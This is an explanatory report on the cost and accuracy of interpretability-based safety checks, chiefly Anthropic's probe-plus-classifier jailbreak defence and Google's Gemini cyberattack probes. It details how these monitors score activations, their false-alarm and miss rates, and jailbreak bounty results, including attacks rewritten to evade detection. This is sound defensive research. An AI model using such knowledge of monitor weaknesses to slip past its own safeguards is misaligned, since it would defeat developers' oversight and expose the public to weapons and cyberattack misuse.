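# Which interpretability tools are cheap enough to run on every deployed frontier model

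## What the tools read and how their cost is counted

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding agents, this means studying the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Interpretability tools read those numbers, translate them into something a person can use, or alter them to find out what they do. Researchers built most of the tools for laboratory research, but some developers now also use them as safety checks, either on a model before its release (a pre-deployment check) or on its live traffic (a runtime check).

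The more familiar kind of check reads text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the use of LLM monitors as common. An LLM monitor is a separate language model that reviews an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. It works only if the text contains signs of bad behaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word monitorability for the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening in their tests of frontier models, which is one reason to want tools that read a model's internals. Another reason is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that monitoring every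 exchange with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. Some interpretability tools cost almost nothing by comparison, but others cost far more per answer than generating the answer does.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers adjusts one after another. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" is different after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

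An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. You can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Several of the tools rely on the finding that directions in this space often match concepts a person can name. The model multiplies its activations by its parameters, or weights, which are set in training and stay fixed while the activations change with each text.

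A forward pass is one run of the model over its input. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again. It stores its results for the earlier tokens, so each new pass processes only the newest one.

A gradient measures how much an output would change if one of the model's internal numbers changed slightly. A backward pass works from the output back through the layers and computes the gradients for all of those numbers at once. Training requires backward passes, but a deployed model that only answers questions never runs them. A tool that needs only activations can therefore reuse the ones computed during ordinary serving, while a tool that needs gradients must compute them separately.

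### What each tool takes in and gives out

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. It takes in the activations for a text and gives out a score, for instance for how likely a request is to seek help with a cyberattack. A probe only reads the model. In the simplest kind, the linear probe, Kramár and colleagues compute the score as

f = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

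where xⱼ is the activation of token j, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and n is the number of tokens. The system flags the text if the score, after a fixed adjustment, exceeds a chosen threshold.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is one direction in activation space. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an engineering post by the interpretability company Goodfire, notes that these directions often correspond to concepts people understand. Engineers can search the active features without deciding in advance what to look for, as they must with a probe. An SAE used this way only reads the model, but engineers can also intervene by turning a feature up or down inside the model to steer it.

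A transcoder is a sparse network trained to imitate a layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, using only a few features. Because it imitates the layer's computation, researchers can use it to trace how features at one layer gave rise to features at the next. An attribution graph extends this tracing through the whole model for one prompt, showing which features led to which others and to the output. Drawing the graph is a form of reading, but its arrows describe the transcoders rather than the original model, so researchers usually test them by intervening in the original model.

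Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher replaces an activation with one from another run and checks whether the behaviour changes. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, used runs from two versions of a model, one from before the later stages of training and one from after. On 238 textbook summaries in a test about authorship, the experimenters copied activations from one version into the other at one layer and one set of positions at a time. From the middle of the network onward, copying the activations at the positions after the text carried over the change in behaviour. Each combination of layer and set of positions required a new run.

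The newest tool in the group, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into the activation. An NLA doesn't change the behaviour of the model it reads. In Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, both models in the pair are copies of the company's model, Claude. Nobody knows independently what an activation means, so Anthropic cannot check the explanation directly. It instead measures how well the second copy rebuilds the activation from the text alone. A good reconstruction shows that the text carried much of the information, but not that every sentence in it is true.

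### Five kinds of cost

The cost of a tool has five parts: the work of building it for a particular model, the computation each time it runs, the data it needs, the time of experts, and access to the model's internals. People who call a tool cheap or expensive often consider only one of these.

The tools differ most in the resources needed to build them. Kramár and colleagues collect activations from a single layer, store them on disk, and then train their probes on much smaller machines than those that can host a production Gemini model. An SAE needs a far larger collection of activations and a dictionary trained on them, and an NLA needs two language models. Activation patching needs little more than code that can write into the model while it runs, but it uses a lot of compute because it requires many runs.

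A probe needs labelled examples, though not necessarily many. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on 3,175, including short attack prompts that cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that probes for malicious inputs relied on instructional phrasing and trigger words. Simple word-count classifiers did just as well, and both failed on new kinds of text. Somebody therefore has to write examples whose labels can't be guessed from vocabulary alone. An SAE needs no labels, but it does need a lot of ordinary text. Goodfire puts the requirement at tens of millions of tokens for smaller models and billions for a model with a trillion parameters.

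Expert time is the hardest cost to estimate. The features in an SAE's dictionary are unlabelled, and language models now do much of the work of figuring out what each one represents. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would cost $1,300 with one language model or $8,500 with a better one, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. There is no obvious way to save as much on deciding which property to look for, or on judging whether an odd feature points to a real danger.

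Access means white-box access, the ability to read or alter a model's activations, gradients or weights. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside auditors have it only if the developer grants some form of it or publishes the weights.

Whether a tool's cost is paid once or for every token makes a large difference. Suppose a tool costs B to build and r per token to run, and the model processes T tokens in its lifetime. The average cost per token is B/T + r. As traffic grows, B/T shrinks toward zero and r stays the same. Heavy use can therefore make a tool with a high build cost affordable, but not one with a high running cost. A pre-deployment check covers a fixed set of prompts, so even a tool with a very high r may be affordable there. Expert time can be a one-time or a recurring cost. Experts name features once per dictionary, but they read alerts for as long as the model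 is in service.

A tool may also need to be built more than once, because developers update their models. Further training changes the weights and therefore the activations, so a tool fitted to the old activations may misread the new ones. How often a tool must be rebuilt is unsettled. In *Represented but misread*, probes transferred between the first and last versions of a model with little loss when they read the tokens of the text itself. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that linear probes still worked after a model was distilled, meaning trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, even though its internal representation had rotated.

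*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen models on examples of refusals degraded standard probes more than probes that describe each activation by its similarity to a set of anchor texts. These anchored probes can also be transferred between models of different sizes. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the percentage chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A probe transferred from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion scored 94.8, compared with 96.0 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was close to chance.

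So a modest update probably leaves many probes usable, although a developer would have to test each one. A new generation of model may have activations of a different length, in which case an ordinary linear probe's list of weights no longer fits. Retraining a probe is a small job, but retraining a large dictionary or an NLA means repeating most of the work of building it.

### Counting operations

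Nearly all the arithmetic in a forward pass is multiplying activations by weights and adding up the results. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N active parameters performs about 2N operations per token. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, derives the rule this way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same rule and explicitly counts only active parameters.

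A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass because it computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Together, the two passes take about 6N operations per token. For interpretability tools, this figure is closer to an upper limit, because a tool that needs gradients only for activations can skip the weight gradients. That removes half of the backward pass and brings its compute closer to that of one forward pass.

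Companies that sell access to frontier models rarely publish their dimensions, so this report uses an open model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as its reference. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Most of the weights sit in 384 blocks called experts, and the model sends each token through only 8 of them, plus one that all tokens share. This design is called mixture of experts. The model has 61 layers, and its activations are 7,168 numbers long. By the 2N rule, a forward pass takes about 64 billion operations per token.

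A linear probe on one layer of this model multiplies 7,168 numbers by 7,168 learned weights and adds up the products. This takes 14,336 operations per token, roughly one part in 4.5 million of the forward pass. The activation requires no extra computation because the model already computes it to answer. More elaborate probes add arithmetic to this small baseline. The probe's share of the computation is even smaller in larger models. *Kimi K3*, the model card of K2's successor, lists 104 billion active parameters and the same width of 7,168, so the same probe would run beside a forward pass that takes more than three times as much computation.

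The 2N rule has a weak spot in long inputs, since it leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) adds a term for it:

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

The added term stays fairly small while the context is shorter than about twelve times the width, or about 86,000 tokens at a width of 7,168. Agents that work through large code repositories can go well past that. Kimi K2's designers calculated that at 128,000 tokens, doubling the number of attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) from 64 to 128 would add 83% to the operations. Work that scales with the number of heads must therefore make up about four fifths of the total at that length with 64 heads, and each token actually takes several times 64 billion operations. The number of operations a linear probe needs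 per token does not grow with the context, so the rule overstates the probe's share at these lengths.

### What the operation count leaves out

Overhead is the extra computation a check adds, as a share of the computation needed to serve the model. It doesn't fully capture the time a check adds, because machines also spend time moving data. Goodfire distinguishes two phases of serving. While the model reads a prompt, the chips process many tokens at once, and the pace depends on how fast they can do arithmetic. While it writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the pace depends on how fast the chips can fetch data from memory. In the writing phase, a little extra arithmetic may add no time, but a tool that has to fetch its own large dictionary may add more time than its operation count suggests. The amount of data to move also depends on where the tool runs. A linear probe next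 to the model can keep a running total and discard each activation, but a tool on another machine needs the activations themselves, about 14 kilobytes per token per layer at two bytes per number. Serving software also merges and splits requests for speed, which makes activations awkward to collect.

The figure of one part in 4.5 million leaves out engineers' work. Kramár and colleagues thank fifteen people by name in their acknowledgements for helping to add probes to production Gemini deployments, but they don't give hours, so the cost of that work can't be calculated.

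For a runtime check, the largest hidden cost is usually the false alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that a check flags by mistake. The false negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it misses. Both can look excellent while the check is close to useless in practice, because the behaviour it is meant to catch is rare. Take a million exchanges of which 100 are harmful, and a check with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%:

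| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The check catches nine tenths of the harmful exchanges, but fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges it flags is harmful. Reviewing all 10,089 flags at two minutes each would take a person about 336 hours. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly one flag in twelve would then be correct.

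This arithmetic is the reason for the cascade, in which a check that uses little compute covers all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. If the second check is an LLM monitor as large as the monitored model, and it rereads each flagged exchange in full, a 1% false positive rate still adds about 1% to the compute used for serving, some 45,000 times what the linear probe itself adds. Making the probe more accurate would therefore save far more compute than reducing the probe's own computation.

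Kramár and colleagues built this priority into their thresholds. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic at 50, a missed attack at 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question at 2. Other operators could reasonably choose different weights. A laboratory worried about a single catastrophic exchange would put more weight on misses and accept the extra review.

A model update can change these rates even if the probe stays the same. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the probe still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones as well as before and its AUROC is unchanged, but more harmless texts exceed the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests for this by keeping the probe and threshold fixed and comparing the false positive rate on the same prompts before and after an update. The paper cites advice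 from Das and Fioretto to retrain probes after fine-tuning and recalibrate them after model updates. On the step those two had studied, from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-following version, the false positive rate changed by less than a factor of two. In the example above, a doubling would add 10,000 false alarms per million exchanges. Resetting the threshold takes comparatively little work, because when harmful exchanges are this rare, a sample of ordinary traffic from the new model is nearly all harmless and shows how often the probe now fires by mistake. The developer still needs labelled attacks to measure how many the probe now misses, since ordinary traffic provides very little information about that.

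## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers: a probe on every exchange

Anthropic has published the relative compute use of four successive designs of a runtime check against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training and extract harmful information. In the latest design, a linear probe reads every exchange. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. It expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.

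Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models fine-tuned to recognise requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another model writes their training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what isn't. According to Anthropic's January 2026 post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to compute and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

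### Four designs and their costs

The first version used two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that got past both, because some harmful exchanges look innocent unless you read the prompt and the answer together. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the whole conversation while the model writes. The new classifier was the size of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The old answer classifier was smaller, so the change increased compute by 50%.

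The third design used two exchange classifiers in sequence. The smaller one screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the main classifier, which was fine-tuned from the newer Haiku 4.5 and was about three times as large. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4. The fourth design replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, and compute fell by a further factor of about 8.

The paper gives these costs relative to the original pair of classifiers. Multiplying them by Anthropic's 23.7% gives a rough share of serving compute:

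| Design | Relative cost | Approximate overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 23.7% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Linear probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% |

Going from 150 to 3.5 is a 43-fold reduction, which the paper rounds to "over 40x". The final 0.8% is consistent with the "roughly 1%" that Anthropic gives for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The 0.8% is approximate because it combines the 23.7% from the 2025 system with relative compute figures whose baseline is a later reimplementation of that system.

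### Reusing computation the model has already done

The idea of replacing a classifier with a probe came from an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the service by about 25%. Both models read the same prompt, so the filter repeats much of the work the larger model has already done. To avoid this, the researchers tried training probes on the larger model's activations. They also tried copying the model's final layer and retraining the copy as a classifier, with the activations from the layer before as its input.

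For comparison, Anthropic trained ordinary classifiers from smaller models that took 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute to run as the model they guarded. All of them learned from about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The single retrained layer performed about as well as the 25% classifier, and the better probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve performance.

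The paper uses compute overheads of 4.25% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probe, but these are illustrative values, because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model. Judging by the operation counts for Kimi K2, 0.1% is almost certainly far too high for the probe. In the paper's tests of cascades, putting a probe or a retrained layer in front of the most expensive classifier cut compute more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. The probe was the best first stage when the budget was below 5% of the large model's compute.

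One probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt and scored below even the 0.6% classifier. In a long prompt, the dangerous part may be only a few sentences, so averaging dilutes its signal, a problem that shaped the later design. A probe that scored each token separately and then kept a running average of recent scores did much better with the same kind of training.

In these tests, nobody was trying to beat the probes. The test set included prompts from red-teamers (testers hired to attack a system), but they had been attacking other classifiers on other models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues said that probes might be weaker under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model the attacker is manipulating.

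### How the probe works

The 2026 probe reads every layer. At each token the system joins the activations from all the layers into one long list, a, and computes a score for token t:

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

Here w is the list of learned weights, as in the single-layer probe, and b is a learned constant. A standard function turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a strongly negative score means almost certainly harmless.

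On Kimi K2, which has 61 layers, this would take about 874,000 operations per token, 61 times as many as a probe on one layer but only about 1/73,000 of the operations in the forward pass. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, would need about 8 billion operations per token.

Single tokens give noisy scores, and one stray spike could cut off a harmless answer. During training the system therefore averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

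s(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

In live use, the system switches to an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running value. This has nearly the same effect but requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

The labels are a harder problem, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to classify the exchange at every token so that it can stop an answer partway through. Two exchanges might share the same harmless opening before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would treat that opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on text that contains nothing dangerous.

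Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by weighting the tokens unequally. The training error for an exchange is the weighted sum of the errors at its tokens, with

weight(t) = exp(s(t)) / Σ exp(s(u))

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens u in the exchange. A token with an averaged score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. In the exchange that turns harmful, the opening gets almost no weight, so the probe can go on scoring it as harmless without a penalty. In the exchange that stays harmless, any token with a high score gets most of the weight, and the probe pays heavily for it. This suits the way the check works in practice, since a single false alarm anywhere in an answer blocks everything after it.

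The probe needs no token-by-token annotation, and it was trained on the same synthetic exchanges as the external classifiers. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 supplied graded labels, though the simple harmful-or-harmless labels from the synthetic data worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the exchanges didn't improve the probe. A developer that already has such a classifier can therefore train a probe with little extra work on data, but one starting from nothing first has to write the constitution and build the pipeline that generates the examples.

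The Anthropic team recomputed activations during training because moving them out of the chips' fast memory took far longer than computing them again. They tried several probes on each fresh batch. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, stored their activations, which came from a single layer. The number of layers may partly explain the difference. At two bytes per number, the activations from every layer of Kimi K2 for one exchange of 10,000 tokens would fill almost 9 gigabytes.

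### Which parts of the probe matter

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team tested variants on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to extract weapons information. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The team set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and compared how many attacks got through.

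About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all the layers. Every version with fewer layers did worse. Adding either the sliding window or the weighting helped, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. With all the layers, the window and the weighting, the probe let through fewer attacks than the small external classifier from the earlier cascade, and only slightly more than the one built on Haiku 4.5.

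The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. If it were the only check, biologists and chemists would get most of the unnecessary refusals, even if the overall rate on ordinary conversations were held at 0.1%.

### Why the probe works better with a second opinion

In the final system, when the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the result is high enough. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Refusing 5.5% of requests outright would make the product unusable. With the second stage, about 99% of the escalated exchanges go through, perhaps after a short delay, and the system refuses the rest,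 including some harmless requests.

A miss by the first stage is more serious than a false alarm, because the exchange never reaches the better classifier. The team therefore set the first threshold in its earlier cascade low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted the resulting false alarms.

Combining the scores also makes the verdict more accurate. On the red-teaming exchanges, averaging the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. It also beat an average of two external classifiers, which takes more compute, probably because the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes. Their rankings of the attacks agreed less closely than those of the two external classifiers, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. The probe uses what the guarded model computed from the text, which a separate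 model has no access to. The results for the combinations are slightly inflated because the team chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

The 5.5% of exchanges that reach the larger classifier also account for nearly all of the remaining compute. In the earlier cascade, a classifier a third of the size read everything and the larger one read a tenth, so together they used about 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger one on all traffic. The cascade's relative compute was 27.8, so running the larger one on everything would take about 64. The larger classifier's 5.5% share of that is 3.5, which matches the reported figure for the final system, so the probe's own compute is too small to show after rounding.

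By the same calculation, the probe accounts for only part of the 40-fold reduction. Going from 150 to 64 is a 2.3-fold reduction, which comes from a newer model and better serving software. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put this part at 3-fold, so some of the inputs must be quite rough. The remaining 18-fold reduction comes from running the classifier on only 5.5% of exchanges.

On the stored attacks, the team used a hundredth of the compute needed to run the Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange, and still let through fewer attacks than that classifier alone. Saving that much would mean escalating only about 1% of exchanges, and in production the team chose to escalate more.

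Overhead also depends on the model being guarded. The second stage uses the same compute per exchange whichever model it protects, so its relative overhead is higher for a model that uses less compute. If the guarded model were Haiku 4.5, rereading 5.5% of its exchanges with a classifier of the same size would add at most about 5.5% to its compute.

### What the tests found

The traffic figures come from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real exchanges without acting on the scores. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries and calls it an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is smaller when measured from the team's own reimplementation of the original design, which refused 0.073%. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the two-classifier cascade refused 0.036%, both slightly less than the final system.

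Anthropic tested resistance to attack by offering bounties of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points, and an answer succeeded if it covered at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

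| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Linear probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. None found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call it the most robust system they evaluated.

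The tests found too few high-risk vulnerabilities to support that ranking. If the final system had been exactly as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. Even at the original pair's rate, they would have turned up one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also used different guarded models, and the team replaced four of the eight questions before testing the two cascades. It is safer to conclude that compute fell by a factor of 40 with no sign of a loss in robustness, which is still the important result for this report.

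A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but expert red-teamers outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The published figures for the final system come from Anthropic's own programme, although the UK's AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the non-profit FAR.AI tested various versions of the classifiers.

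These results all concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmless traffic rarely looks like an attack. A check for another kind of misuse would need its own examples and would send its own share of traffic to a second stage. Five checks that each escalated a separate 5.5% of exchanges would together add around 4% to compute, almost all of it from the second stage rather than the probes.

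### Changes since January 2026

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it had repeatedly changed the classifiers to make them more robust and reduce costs, and that it generally runs a new bug bounty before deploying a significant change. More than a hundred people a month were taking part in the standing bounty programme, and the top reward had risen to $45,000. The company knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, but its bounty hunters and outside testers had found private ones, and fixing them had taken longer than it had hoped. This work recurs for as long as the classifiers are in use, and the staff time probably costs far more than the computation for the probe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, thezvi concludes that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels.

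The August report also disclosed that the biological classifiers didn't run on conversations between contractors and Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap arose because this traffic was labeled for internal use, not because of the classifiers' cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* had already warned that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks.

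Anthropic has since added classifiers for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. When Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, it had a new classifier that blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). It also led to more refusals of legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests while it improves them. The 0.05% refusal rate for weapons therefore shouldn't be applied to cybersecurity.

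*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer check that reuses the model's computation differently, by adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. The model has already stored its results for the earlier tokens, so it only has to process the instruction and write a brief verdict. On Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, the check caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026 it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

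Self-assessment takes much less compute than having a second model reread everything, but much more than a probe. Each token of the instruction and the verdict needs a full forward pass, and on a model like Kimi K2 one pass takes as many operations as running the all-layer probe over 73,000 tokens. Self-assessment also happens after the response, so it can send a conversation to a reviewer but can't stop the answer.

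Some misuse doesn't show up in any single exchange. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of a service for business customers who don't let the company keep their conversations. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the service looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's cloud.

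## Google's probes on Gemini: long inputs, training cost and accuracy

Google's probes on Gemini are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, rather than the weapons questions that Anthropic's probe targets. Cyberattack requests often resemble the everyday work of programmers and security staff. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a simple probe trained on short prompts misses nearly every attack hidden in a prompt that long. Kramár and colleagues mostly solved this problem by changing how the probe combines its token scores, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

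### Telling attacks from security work

The probes classify only the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models from 2025, and not the model's answers. A question about how to carry out an SQL injection, a common attack on databases, counts as harmful. Requests to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 or to check code for vulnerabilities count as harmless.

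The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation, but no long prompts. The team deliberately made the test data different, since real traffic rarely matches a training set. The ordinary test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding, while none of the ordinary prompts used to set the thresholds were about coding.

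Other test sets contained conversations that gradually turn malicious, and jailbroken versions of the short attacks. For the long prompts, the team padded short requests with whole software repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The team dropped 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they were built from requests that also appeared in the training data.

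### Four ways to combine token scores

Each probe reads activations from one layer in the middle of the model. The mean-pooled linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. The other designs first pass each token's activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. For token j, the network outputs a list of 100 numbers, yⱼ.

An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns the weights:

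f = Σ aⱼ (v · yⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yₖ)

The learned list v gives each token its score, and the learned list q determines how much that token counts. Each pair of q and v is called a head, and the probe adds up the results from several heads.

MultiMax drops the average and keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head h:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

The max of rolling means is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average inside every window of 10 neighbouring tokens, then takes the highest:

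m(t) = Σ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ, for j from t − 9 to t

f = maxₜ m(t)

For example, suppose a prompt contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens that each score 4, surrounded by harmless tokens that each score −1. The system flags any prompt with a total above 0, and the attention probe gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of a harmless one (a difference of 5 in q · y).

| Method | Passage in a prompt of 100 tokens | Passage in a prompt of 100,000 tokens |
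|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.97 | −0.65 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Max of rolling means | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In the long prompt, the attack barely changes the plain average. Attention helps, but the 99,950 harmless tokens still outweigh the 50 harmful ones. The maximum stays the same however much harmless text surrounds the passage.

With a maximum, a single harmless token that happens to score 4 is enough to flag the whole prompt, and a million-token prompt has a million chances to contain one. A rolling mean guards against this. If the other nine tokens in the window score −1 and all ten have equal weight, the window averages −0.5 and the prompt passes.

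The test results on long prompts follow the same pattern:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues also tried the running average from Anthropic's 2025 study, taking its highest value over the prompt. It missed 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts.

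All of these designs use very little computation. On a model as wide as Kimi K2, the small network and ten heads would take about 1.5 million operations per token. That is about 100 times as many as a linear probe on one layer, but only 1/44,000 of the forward pass. This fits the paper's figure of over 10,000 times less computation than a language model doing the same job.

Attention might seem to require going back over all the earlier tokens whenever a new one arrives, which would be expensive at a million tokens. The team shows that it doesn't. The probe can keep a running average A for each head and update it with

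A(new) = A(old) + β (v · y − A(old))

where β is the new token's share of all the attention weight so far. It needs to store only A and the running total of the weights. The rolling version also stores the scores from the current window and the highest average so far.

### Accuracy against three Gemini models

The team chose the max of rolling means for most of its further tests. It compared this probe with three Gemini models, each given the request and a fixed prompt asking for a verdict. Eight alternative prompts each reduced one kind of error but increased another.

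| | Probe | Flash Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short, about security | 6.7% | 25.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Several turns, about security | 11.5% | 14.8% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Long, ordinary | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Several turns | 26.3% | 27.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
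| Long | 3.0% | 55.4% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 10.6% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Rewritten to avoid detection | 42.5% | 41.8% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| **Weighted error** | 2.64% | 3.71% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

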